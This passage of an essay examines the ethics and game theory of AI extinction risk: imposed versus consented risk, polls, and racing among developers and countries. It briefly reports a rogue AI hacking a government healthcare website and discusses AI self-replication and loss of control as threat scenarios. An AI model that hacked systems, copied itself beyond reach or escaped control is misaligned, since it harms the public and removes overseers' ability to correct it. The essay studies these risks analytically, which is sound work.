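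Fixing small failures could make matters worse. In *AI Safety* (2024), the philosophers Cappelen, Dever and Hawthorne imagine a rock climber who is certain to fall eventually. Chalk improves her grip, so she falls from a greater height and would have been better off without it. Likewise, if an AI failure is certain and grows worse the longer it takes to arrive, safety measures that only postpone it do harm. But this argument depends mainly on the failure being certain. A climber with better equipment may reach the top, and some measures, like a rope, also limit the damage from a fall.

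### Failures that people can survive

People can learn from an AI failure only if they notice it, can stop the system and are still around to build a better one. Most failures so far have met these conditions. Russell told Handelsblatt that the payments company Klarna replaced customer service staff with AI, then rehired people six months later because the AI worked badly. Bhardwaj writes in *AI giants are one big mistake away from catastrophe* that a rogue AI hacked a government healthcare website in Australia. That failure was more serious, but the developers could still investigate it and change their safeguards.

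Humanity would also survive much larger disasters. Russell's examples include an attack on financial markets and a small engineered pandemic, which might kill thousands or even millions of people. Whitworth reports that the head of one AI company told Russell that a disaster on the scale of Chernobyl is the best we can hope for, because nothing less would persuade governments to regulate. This is a grim version of LeCun's process, in which people learn from the first large accident.

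Extinction and a permanent loss of control fail the test by definition. Hidden failures may also fail it if people discover them too late to correct them. Geoffrey Irving, formerly chief scientist of the AI Security Institute, fears that even the main disagreements about AI's safety will stay unresolved until it is too late (Irving, 2026, *We Won't Know the Answers to AI's Most Important Questions*).

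A system that copies itself to other computers is near the boundary between recoverable and unrecoverable accidents. Its developers can learn from the accident if they can find and delete every copy, but otherwise they may lose the chance to correct whatever the system does next. Self-replication is therefore a sensible place for one of Russell's red lines, even for someone who accepts most of what LeCun says about jet engines.

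## Risks people accept and risks imposed on them

Most of the people who died while engineers were making airliners safer had at least chosen to fly. The risk from superintelligence is imposed on nearly everyone, meaning that they bear it because of someone else's decision and without having agreed to it. Nobody can opt out of a world with superintelligence, and if it caused human extinction, people who had never used AI would die too.

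Shrader-Frechette (1998), in *Risk*, makes a similar distinction between individual risks, such as eating saturated fat, and societal risks, such as liquefied natural gas plants. Societal risks cause more ethical controversy because people have less choice about them.

### From prudence to permission

Under the boarding rule, the passenger bears the risks of flying and of staying behind, and gets the benefit of the trip. A developer deciding for other people may weigh its own gain instead of theirs.

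Suppose an AI project is worth $1 million to a developer and $20,000 to a stranger. Both value a statistical life at $10 million, and neither is in danger if the project stops. The developer should accept a risk of death of up to 10 percent, and the stranger up to 0.2 percent. If the real risk is 5 percent, the developer is prudent to go ahead, but the stranger faces 25 times the risk they would accept.

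So telling everyone to be prudent doesn't solve the problem. The plane analogy asks whether the reader would board, but most readers have no boarding decision to make about AI. Harari and colleagues half acknowledge this when they write that companies are racing to put all of humanity on the plane. Their complaint then becomes an argument about what some people may do to others:

1. It is wrong to expose people to a serious risk of death without their agreement, unless there is a special justification.
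2. Developers of the most capable AI expose everyone to such a risk.
3. Most people have not agreed to it.
4. So the developers are acting wrongly, unless they have a special justification.

This argument can succeed even if the gamble is good for the people exposed to it. A surgeon wrongs a competent patient by operating against her will, even if the operation was her best chance. But the argument also needs an account of what counts as a special justification, because people routinely expose each other to small risks of death.

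### Starr's factor of a thousand

In 1969 the engineer Chauncey Starr tried to measure how much more risk people tolerate when they choose it. He assumed that society had found a roughly optimal balance of risk and benefit for each activity by trial and error, so he could infer acceptable risk from accident records. He plotted death rates against the money value of the benefits, with one curve for voluntary activities and another for involuntary ones. He concluded that, for the same benefit, the public would accept roughly 1,000 times as much risk from a voluntary activity as from an involuntary one. Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein, in *The Psychometric Study of Risk Perception*, give skiing and food preservatives as examples of the two. Starr also concluded that the acceptable risk rises with the cube of the benefit.

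Taken literally, his ratio would make the case against AI much stronger. A trip worth $1,000 justifies a voluntary risk of 1 in 10,000, so an imposed risk with the same benefit would have to be below 1 in 10 million.

The ratio rests on very little data. Otway and Cohen (1975), in *Revealed Preferences*, reexamined Starr's figures and found only four points on the involuntary curve: motor vehicles, commercial aviation, electric power and natural hazards. Starr thus classed airline passengers as involuntary risk-takers, whereas in the plane analogy they are the model of people free to refuse a risk. Natural hazards had no measured benefit, so Starr had placed that point arbitrarily. When Otway and Cohen fitted a curve to the other three points, risk rose with about the sixth power of benefit, compared with the power of 1.8 on the voluntary curve. The two fitted curves cross, so there is no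 constant ratio between them, and Otway and Cohen call any such number speculative.

Otway and Cohen's example of electricity shows how much the result depends on the way benefit is measured. Starr used electricity's contribution to national income to put its benefit at about $1,000 per person. Otway and Cohen show that a different but reasonable method, based on the output of the utility industry, gives about $100. If acceptable risk rises with the cube of the benefit, a tenfold change in benefit is equivalent to a thousandfold change in risk. The whole gap would then disappear for electricity, because its revised point would lie on the *voluntary* curve.

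Otway and Cohen do think that personal control and the possibility of avoiding a risk play an important part in whether people accept it. People who cited Starr's numbers often left out the caveats he had attached to them.

### Asking people directly

Baruch Fischhoff, Paul Slovic and colleagues doubted that accident records show which risks people find acceptable, so in 1978 they surveyed members of the Oregon League of Women Voters and their husbands. The participants rated the risks or the benefits of 30 activities and technologies, from swimming to nuclear power, and said how much safer each should be or how much riskier it could acceptably be. They also scored each one on nine scales, including how voluntary, controllable, new and dreaded its risks were.

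Half of the judgements were that an activity should be safer. This is a serious problem for Starr's method, which assumes that people are content with the risks they live with. People may put up with a risk because they can't do anything about it. Someone who applied his method to AI could therefore wrongly conclude that, since the public hasn't stopped the developers, it accepts the danger.

The 1978 study supported Starr's view that people tolerate more risk for more benefit, though only weakly, with correlations of 0.42 and 0.31 in the two groups of participants. It gave less support to his emphasis on choice. According to Slovic and colleagues, familiarity, control, fairness, knowledge and the potential for catastrophe also seem to affect what people accept. These features tend to go together, as people also rate voluntary hazards as controllable and well known. Skiers, for example, choose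 to ski, but they also know the dangers and can reduce them through skill, and ski accidents usually kill only one or two people at a time.

Fox-Glassman and Weber repeated the study online in 2013 with 75 Americans (*What makes risk acceptable?*, 2016). Across the 30 activities, the correlation between how involuntary and how uncontrollable people rated the risks was 0.80. The table gives some of the average ratings. In the last column, a number below 1 means people would accept more risk than there is now.

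| Activity | Involuntary (1 to 7) | Controllable (1 to 7) | Dreaded (1 to 7) | Times safer it should be |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skiing | 1.6 | 5.1 | 2.2 | 12.1 |
| Smoking | 1.7 | 5.0 | 2.7 | 1.0 |
| Commercial aviation | 2.9 | 2.7 | 4.5 | 0.7 |
| Surgery | 4.0 | 2.7 | 4.6 | 3.4 |
| Pesticides | 4.6 | 3.3 | 3.7 | 0.7 |
| Nuclear power | 5.1 | 2.2 | 5.3 | 2.5 |

(The last column comes from the 33 participants who had rated risks rather than benefits.)

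Respondents wanted skiing to be 12 times safer but would have accepted slightly more risk from pesticides. If they cared most about whether a risk is chosen, they would have demanded the largest improvements from pesticides and nuclear power. The sample was small, and the skiing figure is so odd that a few extreme answers may have produced it. Still, the results are far from showing that people accept chosen risks a thousand times greater than imposed ones.

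Patients sign a consent form for surgery, yet participants placed it in the middle of the scale, presumably because a sick person has little real choice.

Fox-Glassman and Weber found that dread influenced perceived risk more than it had in 1978, and that lack of choice and control contributed more to dread. An AI catastrophe would score badly on almost every scale, since it would be involuntary, uncontrollable, new, poorly understood and fatal to huge numbers of people at once. From this research we can predict that people will object strongly to the risk, but not how much of their objection will be about consent.

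Some critics thought the psychologists were studying the wrong thing. Slovic and colleagues summarise the "particularly cynical view" of Otway and a co-author, who argued in 1982 that disputes about technology are really about whether the institutions making decisions are legitimate and whether they share hazards and benefits fairly. This view may have been too cynical about nuclear power, but it describes much of the argument about AI companies.

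### A right not to be exposed to risk

Suppose someone plays Russian roulette on a sleeping stranger, and the gun doesn't fire. The stranger wakes up unharmed and never finds out. Most people would still think the player had wronged the stranger. A natural explanation is that people have a right not to be exposed to risk as well as a right not to be harmed.

Robert Nozick raised the standard problem for this view in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974) by asking how small a probability of harm has to be before imposing it stops violating someone's rights. If no probability is small enough, nobody may drive or light a gas stove in a block of flats, because both carry some chance of harming someone else even when done carefully.

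An obvious repair is to limit the right to risks above some threshold. The threshold needs a justification, but driving at least suggests a level that people tolerate. An average American has about a 1 in 10,000 chance of dying in a car crash each year. Evan Hubinger's estimate for AI, spread evenly over the decade, is more than 100 times that, and the AI Impacts median of 5 percent within a century, spread the same way, is about five times that. On either estimate, AI developers impose more risk than all drivers together. But someone who puts the risk of an AI catastrophe at 1 in 100,000 a year could accept the same right and threshold and conclude that AI developers don't violate the right.

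Steigleder (2012), in *Risk and Rights*, tries to avoid Nozick's problem by counting the rights of the people who impose risks as well as those of the people exposed. A ban on driving would protect pedestrians, but it would also limit everyone's freedom to travel, including their own. AI developers also have rights to do research and run a business. Those rights seem unlikely to outweigh a 5 percent chance of killing everyone, though they might outweigh a very small chance.

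*Probability, normalcy and the right against risk imposition* (2024) suggests changing the idea of risk instead, by separating how *probable* a harm is from how *normal* it would be. Roughly, a harm is abnormal if it would call for a special explanation. When a careful driver hits somebody, people look for an explanation, such as a failed brake or a child running into the road, but a revolver going off during Russian roulette needs no further explanation.

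This distinction gives the roulette comparison a meaning that doesn't depend on the odds. If an AI company had sound reasons to think its system was safe, a catastrophe would be like the driver's accident. But Anna Wang, who works at Anthropic, wrote in a post reproduced by Zeteo that there is not yet a viable scientific plan for the risks of AI that improves itself. If she is right, a catastrophe caused by such a system would be terrible but not very puzzling.

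### What each person could reject

In T. M. Scanlon's contractualism, the best-known version of the theory, an act is wrong if every set of rules permitting it could reasonably be rejected by someone. Rules are judged by the strength of individual complaints, so a large number of small benefits can't simply outweigh one person's grave loss.

Suppose a vaccine saves one child in a thousand from a fatal disease and kills one in a million. Before anyone knows who will be unlucky, every child has better prospects with the vaccine, so nobody has a good reason to reject a rule that allows it. Some contractualists think this argument is too simple, because some child will eventually die from the vaccine, and that child has a very strong complaint.

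With AI, people's interests differ even before anyone knows the outcome. Suppose advanced AI has a 5 percent chance of killing everyone now, and otherwise adds two years to each life. A 20-year-old with 60 years left would lose 3 expected years and gain 1.9, a net loss of 1.1 years. An 80-year-old with 10 years left would lose half a year and gain 1.9, a net gain of 1.4 years. Whether development goes ahead or stops, one of them can object.

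The old man's complaint is larger in years, but the 20-year-old's may still be stronger, because he has already had a long life and because the developer would be killing her, whereas a halt would only leave him to die of old age. So contractualism doesn't give a simple verdict on AI. But under contractualism a developer can't justify the gamble by its total or average expected benefit, since the 20-year-old gets nothing from an expected gain to the world as a whole.

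### A fair exchange

The philosopher Sven Ove Hansson starts from a right not to be exposed to risk but allows other considerations to override it. In *Philosophical Perspectives on Risk* (2004), he argues that an imposed risk is acceptable if it belongs to a fair system of exchanging risks and benefits that works to the advantage of the person exposed. This explains why driving is permissible. A pedestrian puts up with some danger from other people's cars, and in return may drive, ride in ambulances and have groceries delivered.

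AI doesn't easily meet this condition. A farmer in Malawi and a shareholder in Anthropic would both die if AI caused human extinction, but the shareholder stands to gain far more if all goes well. The farmer also can't expose the company to a comparable risk. At $10 million per statistical life, a 5 percent risk of death costs each person $500,000, so the benefits would have to be enormous and widely shared for everyone to benefit overall.

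Nate Soares's "apocalypse insurance", in which companies pay everybody in advance, comes fairly close to what Hansson's view requires. Stuart Russell asks for something similar in Handelsblatt's *Es ist Zeit, den CEO loszuwerden* (2026), where he says that developers should have to prove that their systems are safe and also benefit people.

If the benefits were large and fairly shared, Hansson's view could permit AI development without everyone's agreement. Some people will find that too permissive, because it lets others decide what is to a person's advantage.

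### Russian roulette and gambling with lives

At an AI summit in New Delhi in February 2026, Russell told AFP that governments were letting private companies "play Russian roulette with every human being on earth", which he called "a total dereliction of duty", according to Fortune (2026). In a podcast interview summarised in TeamDay's *Stuart Russell*, he said the companies do this "without our permission".

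Jacob Coxon made a similar charge on September 8, 2026, when he resigned from Anthropic. He had spent three years at OpenAI and Anthropic working on pretraining, the stage in which a model learns from huge amounts of data. According to Tom's Hardware's *More than 10% chance AI 'could kill all humans'*, he wrote that neither company was acting responsibly. He said both were racing towards self-improving AI and "gambling with our lives".

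The odds in the roulette comparison are at the pessimistic end. A six-shooter with one bullet has a 1 in 6 chance of firing, which is within Geoffrey Hinton's range of 10 to 20 percent. The AI Impacts median of 5 percent would be one bullet in 20 chambers. But a smaller chance wouldn't excuse the player, because it would be wrong to point a gun at a stranger and pull the trigger for fun even if only one chamber in a thousand were loaded.

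The main reason is that the stranger gets nothing out of it. The comparison is unfair to AI developers in this respect, because they are trying to build something that could cure diseases and make people richer, including people who never agreed to the risk. Nick Bostrom rejects the comparison for a related reason, which is that people are already dying of other causes without advanced AI. Coxon's description of a gamble is more accurate on this point, because a gamble can have a large prize for everyone. He objects to the companies staking other people's lives.

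The developers are also risking their own lives. Drake Thomas, another Anthropic employee quoted by Zeteo, wrote that he would give up all his equity for a 1 percent higher chance of surviving, and that he expects many colleagues across the industry would too. This is a good answer to the suspicion that these people care only about money, but not to the objection that they are putting others at risk without consent. A bus driver who speeds on a mountain road is also in danger, but that doesn't make the risk acceptable to the passengers.

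Hubinger's defence, that Anthropic is trying its best, has the same limitation. Doctors testing a new drug are usually trying their best, and they still have to tell participants about the dangers and get their agreement. A textbook chapter, *Experimental Technology & The Principles of Engineering Ethics*, argues that many new technologies resemble such experiments because they expose people to unknown hazards with unknown probabilities. However, a patient can usually leave a drug trial, and the trial can be limited to volunteers, whereas superintelligence cannot be tested only on the people who agree.

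Each of the three ethical views therefore supports part of the accusation. If people have a right against risk, the developers act wrongly when the danger is above the threshold. Under contractualism, they act wrongly if some people have complaints that nobody could outweigh, and on Hansson's view, they act wrongly if they keep most of the benefits. None of the views rules out every AI project, and applying any of them requires some estimate of how large the danger is.

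### What the public wants

Two American polls followed Coxon's resignation. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (September 18, 2026) found that most Americans worry that AI models will act on their own to harm people. They want to slow AI development but not stop it, and are optimistic about scientific advances.

The Associated Press and the research organisation NORC polled 2,140 adults from September 24 to 28. Ortutay and Sanders (2026) report in *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* that 64 percent said AI was developing "too fast", 27 percent said the pace was "about right" and 8 percent said it was "too slow", with a margin of error of 2.9 percentage points. About three-quarters of Democrats thought development was too fast, compared with about half of Republicans. About 8 in 10 adults said it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI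 under human control, and nearly as many wanted it to protect workers. Only about half considered promoting innovation that important.

These polls are good evidence against the claim that the public is happy with the present course. They show stronger support for slowing development and increasing regulation than for a ban. Many of the same people also worry about jobs, so extinction isn't the only reason for their answers.

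Answering a poll, though, is neither consenting to a risk nor refusing one. Each patient who agrees to surgery decides individually, after hearing about a particular operation and its risks. The AP-NORC question about speed didn't name a risk or offer anything in exchange for accepting one. Even if 90 percent had approved of the present pace, they couldn't have consented for the other 10 percent. A poll also doesn't change what happens to the people who answer it. Ron Theusch, a truck driver who spoke to Ortutay and Sanders, said he can't do anything to control AI.

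Noetel's survey of Australians was closer to a request for consent, because respondents could accept or refuse a 1 percent risk of catastrophe in exchange for large benefits. But only half refused, and a developer can't satisfy both groups, since everyone will live in the same world.

Defenders of AI companies are right that consent from every individual is too much to ask of any technology with worldwide effects. If it were required, one person out of eight billion could stop AI, a vaccine factory or a dam. Some other standard should replace unanimous consent, but this argument doesn't settle which one.

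### Roads, vaccines and other public risks

One objection is that all public policy imposes some risk, so if other risky activities are permissible, AI can be too. A government that raises a speed limit can expect more deaths, and it doesn't ask each pedestrian for permission. Nuclear plants, airports and chemical works endanger neighbours who would have preferred not to have them.

The examples show both that imposed risks can be permissible and what governments normally require in return. Regulators limit the danger, as with reactors and airliners. Neighbours can go to court, and victims or their families can often get compensation. If a higher speed limit kills more people than expected, the government can lower it again.

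AI companies operate under few such conditions, and nobody can reverse or compensate for extinction. The objection therefore works well for ordinary AI products, whose harms resemble those of other products, but not for a system that might kill everyone, unless the risk is as small as those governments allow elsewhere.

### The people AI might have saved

Stopping AI could also lead to deaths. If advanced AI would have cured a cancer by 2035, a government that delays it until 2045 leaves ten years of patients without the cure. A critic can say that those patients didn't agree to the delay, so supporters of a pause are imposing a risk on them.

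The usual reply is that failing to save someone is different from killing them. A company that decides not to develop a drug hasn't endangered the people who needed it. This distinction is enough to defend a developer who stops voluntarily, but it is less convincing as a defense of a ban. A government that enforces a ban prevents other people from helping, which is more like stopping a lifeboat crew from setting out than failing to help.

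A better reply is that the rescue would endanger other people. A dying woman may agree to take an experimental drug that could kill her. But she has no right to take it if there is a 5 percent chance that it will start an epidemic and kill everybody else, however good her own odds are. Her right to try to save herself doesn't extend to risking other people's lives. This reply weakens as the risk to others shrinks. If the chance of an epidemic were one in a billion, most people would let her take the drug.

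Patients who lose out from a delay in AI may still have a claim to compensation. Nozick thought the state could legitimately ban a driver with epilepsy from the road because of the higher risk of an accident, but only if the people protected by the ban compensate the driver for the disadvantage, for example by paying for taxis. A society that delayed AI for its own safety might owe its patients similar compensation, which it could provide by spending much more on medical research that doesn't need superintelligence.

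### What a government can authorise

Elected governments may do things that private citizens may not, such as taxing people or quarantining those with an infectious disease. They have even imposed large risks of death. Most of the Americans who served in the Second World War were conscripts, and about 1 in 40 of those who served died. If a legitimate government can send unwilling citizens into that much danger, perhaps it can also authorise the development of AI on their behalf.

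Congress voted for conscription, though, and the public knew what it was authorising. No legislature has voted to accept a stated chance of human extinction in return for AI's benefits. A government doesn't authorise a risk just by failing to ban it, especially when few voters had thought about the danger until recently. This is why Russell accuses governments as well as companies. According to Courthouse News, he thinks the heads of the biggest AI companies understand the danger, and that world leaders are responsible for saving humanity because they can act together.

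A defender of the companies could reply that voters chose a president who opposes slowing down. Ortutay and Sanders report that Donald Trump fears slowing down would give China an advantage. Elected leaders are entitled to make unpopular decisions, so the fact that 67 percent of Americans disapprove of how he has handled AI doesn't settle the matter. But voters in 2024 were choosing between candidates on many issues, so the result is hard to treat as permission for this decision.

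Even an explicit vote to accept the risk would have limits. Democratic constitutions protect some rights from majorities, and children, who would bear the risk longest, could not vote. Americans make up about 4 percent of the world's population. Congress could perhaps accept the danger for them, but it has no authority to accept it for people in India or Nigeria, who never elected it.

The same difficulty is less serious for a government that wants to halt its own AI projects. It would withhold benefits from foreigners but would not itself endanger them. However, its decision could let a more reckless developer elsewhere take the lead.

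## One passenger's choice and a race among developers

Unlike a passenger who stays on the ground, a developer that refuses to build advanced AI is still in danger if its competitors keep building it. How much its refusal reduces that danger depends on how the risks from different developers combine.

### Five developers

Suppose five developers are building advanced AI, and each adds 2 percentage points to the risk of an AI catastrophe, for a total of 10 percent. Each values a catastrophe at −200 and gains 10 by continuing.

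If one developer stops alone, the risk falls to 8 percent. That developer cuts its expected loss by 0.02 × 200 = 4 but gives up 10, so it ends up 6 worse off. If all five stop, the risk disappears. Each then cuts its expected loss by 0.10 × 200 = 20 and gives up 10, so each ends up 10 better off.

| Other developers that continue | Result of continuing | Result of stopping |
|---|---|---|
| None | 6 | 0 |
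| Two | −2 | −8 |
| All four | −10 | −16 |

In every row, a developer does 6 better by continuing. If all five developers reason this way, they all continue and end up with −10 each instead of 0. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma, in which each player does best by acting selfishly, whatever the others do, but all would be better off if everyone held back.

A developer counts only its own share of the harm. Stopping would reduce that share by 4 and the other four developers' combined share by 16. It would also reduce the risk to billions of people who never agreed to it.

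Trust alone can't solve a prisoner's dilemma. A developer that knew the other four would stop would still do better by continuing, because it would get 6 instead of 0. An agreement to stop would need a penalty of more than 6 for breaking it, but it wouldn't need to include all five developers. If three stop together, each avoids a loss of 12 and gives up a gain of 10, so each is better off by 2 even if the others continue. If the agreement ends as soon as one of the three leaves, each has a selfish reason to stay.

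Some precautions make sense for a developer even without an agreement. Removing one percentage point of risk is worth 2 to a single developer and 10 to the five together. A developer should take a precaution that costs it 1 per point, whatever its rivals do, but one that costs it 5 per point makes sense only as part of an agreement.

### When one launch is enough

Suppose that any single launch brings the full 10 percent risk and further launches add nothing. This might be roughly true if the main danger came from the first superintelligence, whoever built it. In that case, a developer that stops alone saves nothing and still gives up 10. Conitzer's tenant in the flammable duplex is in the same position, because the neighbour lights candles anyway.

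This is easier to solve than the prisoner's dilemma, although it looks even less promising. If the other four have all stopped, a developer that continues gains 10 but brings the whole risk on itself, for a result of 10 − 20 = −10. Stopping gives it 0. Each developer would therefore stop if it were sure that the others would, which makes this an assurance problem. The two stable outcomes are that everybody stops or everybody continues, and all five developers prefer the first.

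A developer that continues gets −10 whatever the others do. One that stops gets 0 if its four rivals all stop and −20 if any of them continues. Stopping is therefore the better bet when the chance that all four will stop is above one half. If the developer judges each rival separately, it has to be about 84 percent confident that each will stop. With 19 rivals, it would have to be 96 percent confident in each.

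The developers also have to agree that the danger is large. If just one developer puts the risk at 4 percent, it expects to lose 8 and gain 10, so it will launch even if nobody else does. The others then have no reason to hold back.

In a prisoner's dilemma, an agreement needs somebody to punish cheating, while in an assurance problem the developers mostly need a way to see that their rivals have stopped. The two problems also differ in how far a developer can excuse carrying on by saying that others would build the technology anyway. The excuse is fair if one launch brings all the danger and a rival is certain to launch. If the risks add up, the developer raises the total by 2 points whatever its rivals do.

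### How racing erodes safety

Real developers also choose how careful to be. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models that choice. Each of *n* teams has a random capability between 0 and μ and picks a safety level *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). A team's score is its capability minus *s*, and the team with the highest score builds the first powerful AI. The winner's project succeeds with probability *s* and otherwise ends in disaster. Each team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* is the enmity between teams. When *e* is 1, a team considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

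Suppose no team knows how capable anyone is, including itself. If a team cuts its safety by a tiny amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/μ, and winning instead of losing is worth *s* × *e*. But it already had a 1/*n* chance of winning, and in those cases it has made a disaster more likely by ε. The teams keep cutting until the gain equals the loss:

*s* × *e* / μ = 1 / *n*

So *s* = μ/(*en*), and the chance of disaster is 1 − μ/(*en*), or zero if μ is larger than *en*. The table gives the chance of disaster when μ is 1, that is, when a team can gain as much by dropping every precaution as by going from the lowest possible capability to the highest.

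| | Two teams | Five teams |
|---|---|---|
| Enmity 1, capabilities unknown | 50% | 80% |
| Enmity 1, capabilities known to all | 67% | 83% |
| Enmity 0.5, capabilities unknown | 0% | 60% |
| Enmity 0.5, capabilities known to all | 42% | 67% |

The percentages are no guide to the real risk, because Armstrong and colleagues assume in their model that a team with no precautions is certain to cause a disaster and that teams can't make agreements. Their finding that extra teams and enmity between teams usually increase the risk is more believable, and it is why they suggest merging projects and building trust.

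More surprisingly, the danger increases when teams know each other's capabilities. The strongest team can then take precautions only in proportion to its lead over the runner-up, which in a close race means very few. This is awkward for supporters of a treaty, because inspectors would presumably learn how far each side has got. However, the result applies to teams that are still racing, and a treaty that worked would take them out of the race. Armstrong and colleagues also note that secrecy makes agreements harder to reach.

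### Katja Grace's thin ice

Katja Grace, who ran the AI Impacts surveys, doubts that developers are in an arms race in the first place. Grace (2022), in *Let's think about slowing down AI*, starts with two players who can each pay 1 unit to build weapons. If only one of them builds, it takes 10 units from the other. Building is always the better choice, so this is a prisoner's dilemma. Then she supposes that what they build is AI, with a 50 percent chance of destroying everything if either player builds it. Destruction costs both players 10. A player's average results become:

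| | Rival builds | Rival doesn't build |
|---|---|---|
| Build | −6 | −1 |
| Don't build | −10 | 0 |

Now each player should do whatever the other does, so the arms race has become an assurance problem.

Whether AI development is an arms race depends partly on the level of risk and on how much worse the players think extinction is than losing to a rival. Grace made up her payoffs to illustrate a point, and they treat the two outcomes as equally bad. With those payoffs, a player should always build if the chance of destruction is below 45 percent and never build if it is above 90 percent, so a 10 percent risk would leave the players in an ordinary arms race. If extinction is ten times as bad as losing, the 45 percent threshold falls to about 8 percent, and a 10 percent risk is enough to create an assurance problem.

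In a 2023 essay for TIME, Grace proposed replacing the arms race analogy with one about a crowd standing on thin ice, with riches on the far shore. Everyone could reach the riches by stepping carefully, but one person thinks that Bob might sprint, and that it would be better to sprint first, more carefully than he would. If the ice breaks, they all fall in. She points out that somebody can win a real arms race, whereas the AI itself may win a race to build it.

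People can race even when it doesn't serve their interests. In *AI as a Trojan horse race*, Grace (2026) imagines cities hurrying to drag wooden horses through their gates before their enemies do. The horses might hold treasure or enemy soldiers, and nobody can tell which by watching another city pull one in.

Grace's 2022 essay answers a stronger version of the case for racing. In this version, a rival will build AI regardless and would use it worse than you would, so even a small chance of surviving and winning might justify joining the race. She replies that your safety research may make the rival's AI safer too. In one of her models, the rival puts everything into speed, unsafe AI has a 7 percent chance of causing doom, and half the value of your safety work carries over to the rival. Under those assumptions, you should put all your effort into safety, even though that cuts your chance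 of finishing first from 50 percent to zero. She thinks her models probably aren't very good, and concludes only that the case for racing is much less obvious than people assume.

That conclusion seems right, but it's weaker than "AI is not an arms race". As Grace admits, researchers and investors who want fame and fortune may care far more about coming first than society does, so they could be in a real arms race even if humanity isn't. Developers also disagree about how thick the ice is, and the one who thinks it will hold is the most likely to sprint.

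### One country pays and every country benefits

Spending on safety raises the same difficulty. Jones estimates how much of it is worthwhile by treating society as one person who both pays and benefits. The economist Judith Chevalier, in her discussion of his paper, observes that a country which reduces the risk of extinction pays the full cost but shares the benefit with the rest of the world. Economists call such a benefit a public good, and countries tend to provide too little of it.

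Suppose a programme costs $1 trillion over ten years and cuts the risk by 0.03 percentage points. At $10 million per statistical life, that cut is worth about $1 trillion to 340 million Americans, which just covers the cost. It is worth $15 billion to the 5 million people of a country like New Zealand. If the United States split into 68 countries of that size, none of them would pay for the programme alone, although the danger and the total number of people would not have changed.

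Jones's comparison with Covid-19 leaves out this problem. People who stayed at home reduced their own risk more than anyone else's, and a government that paid for vaccines could give them to its own citizens first. Chevalier thinks asteroid defence is a closer comparison. NASA and the European Space Agency account for nearly all spending on it worldwide. By her estimate, Europe spends about half as much per person as the United States, and other countries spend almost nothing.

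She expects AI to be harder, because developing it brings immediate profits. Other countries might respond to American limits on AI by taking greater risks. In the five-developer example, if one developer stops and each of the other four then adds 2.5 points of risk instead of 2, the total is back at 10 percent.

Still, countries sometimes cooperate on such things. American scientists are taking part in Europe's Hera mission, which is on its way to an asteroid to examine the results of the impact by NASA's DART mission.

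### What critics conclude

Critics use the race to argue that the plane analogy is useless for policy:

1. Prudence recommends refusing a risk when refusing removes it at a reasonable price.
2. A developer or a country that stops alone pays a high price and removes little or none of the risk.
3. So the prudence of a passenger tells us nothing about what governments should do about AI.

The premises are plausible, and they show that "this company should stop" does not follow directly from "you wouldn't board". In the five-developer example, a prudent developer continues.

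But the third step goes too far, because the same example shows that all five developers would gain from stopping together. Each would give up 10 to avoid an expected loss of 20, which is the passenger's comparison applied to a group. Prudence therefore gives the developers a reason to want an agreement and governments a reason to arrange one. Grace adds that if the United States would slow down were it not for China, China is in an excellent position to propose that both slow down.

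This reply shows that an agreement would be worth having, but not that anyone can get one. A failed agreement could also leave its most honest member worst off. In the prisoner's dilemma, a developer that stops while all the others cheat ends up with −16, compared with −10 if nobody had tried to agree. It also matters how much a developer loses by stopping, which is 10 in the example but much harder to estimate for a real pause.

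### What the developers said in 2026

Many people building AI now describe their situation this way. In *Pacing the Frontier*, a statement published in July 2026, 1,171 employees of leading AI companies wrote that every company and country is under "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow" the automation of AI research. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for controlling the pace. The signatories included Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. The Decoder pointed out that they were asking for the ability to slow down and did not call for a pause.

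Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) used the problem's usual name, the prisoner's dilemma, but the statement fits an assurance problem equally well. John Schulman, the chief scientist of Thinking Machines, signed it partly because it "helps establish common knowledge" that developers may need to coordinate. Common knowledge is very useful when developers would stop if they were sure the others would too, but of little use when they would cheat anyway.

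Coinlive reports that Anthropic dropped a promise to pause training until its safeguards were ready, and that Jared Kaplan, a co-founder, told TIME such a promise is meaningless if competitors push ahead. Kaplan seems to think that stopping alone achieves nothing, which is true if any single launch brings the full danger. If each launch adds to the risk instead, a lone pause is expensive for the company but still makes everyone a little safer.

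On September 12, four days after Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic, Amodei published an essay calling for slower development. Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Demis Hassabis endorsed it within nine hours, according to *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026). David Sacks, a former Trump official, dared OpenAI and Anthropic to slow down without waiting for the government. If they didn't, he wrote, people would know they were only trying to get regulations that suited them.

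Sacks's test is unfair, because a developer that sincerely wants everyone to slow down can still lose by slowing down first. But a developer that only wanted to hold back its competitors would also call for everyone to slow down, so the endorsements aren't strong evidence of sincerity either. Actions that put a company at a disadvantage are better evidence. *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (Huamani and Chan, 2026) reports that Anthropic committed to giving outside evaluators access like that of its own employees, whatever other companies did, and that Altman said OpenAI would follow. This may be one of those precautions that a company can take alone without losing much.

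Amodei accepts that rivals limit what American companies can do. He wrote that democracies can slow down only by as much as their lead over China, because Chinese projects would otherwise overtake them. The strongest team in Armstrong and colleagues' model faces the same limit.

Amodei ranks possible international agreements by difficulty. The easiest would ban obviously dangerous uses of AI, such as making biological weapons. Agreeing to test models before release would be harder, and agreeing on a speed limit for AI that improves itself would be harder still. A general slowdown or pause would be the hardest. He argues that going from "extremely fast" to "only somewhat fast" would give up little strategic advantage and might make AI much safer. In the five-developer example, this amounts to finding a precaution that costs much less than 10 and still removes a good part of the risk.

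Sandra Wachter of the Oxford Internet Institute told Huamani and Chan that the necessary cooperation is "highly unrealistic" in the current state of the world. Aidan Gomez, who runs the Canadian AI company Cohere, objects because he fears that a few powerful companies in one country would write the rules for everyone. An agreement that benefits all five developers who make it can still be unfair to a developer outside it.

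### The talks between Washington and Beijing

Chow (2026) reports in *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* that the United States and China agreed at a Beijing summit in May 2026 to begin new talks on AI safety. By September the two countries were discussing a system for notifying each other of AI incidents that threaten national security. In *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety*, Lim and Kok (2026) name mistrust as one of the main obstacles.

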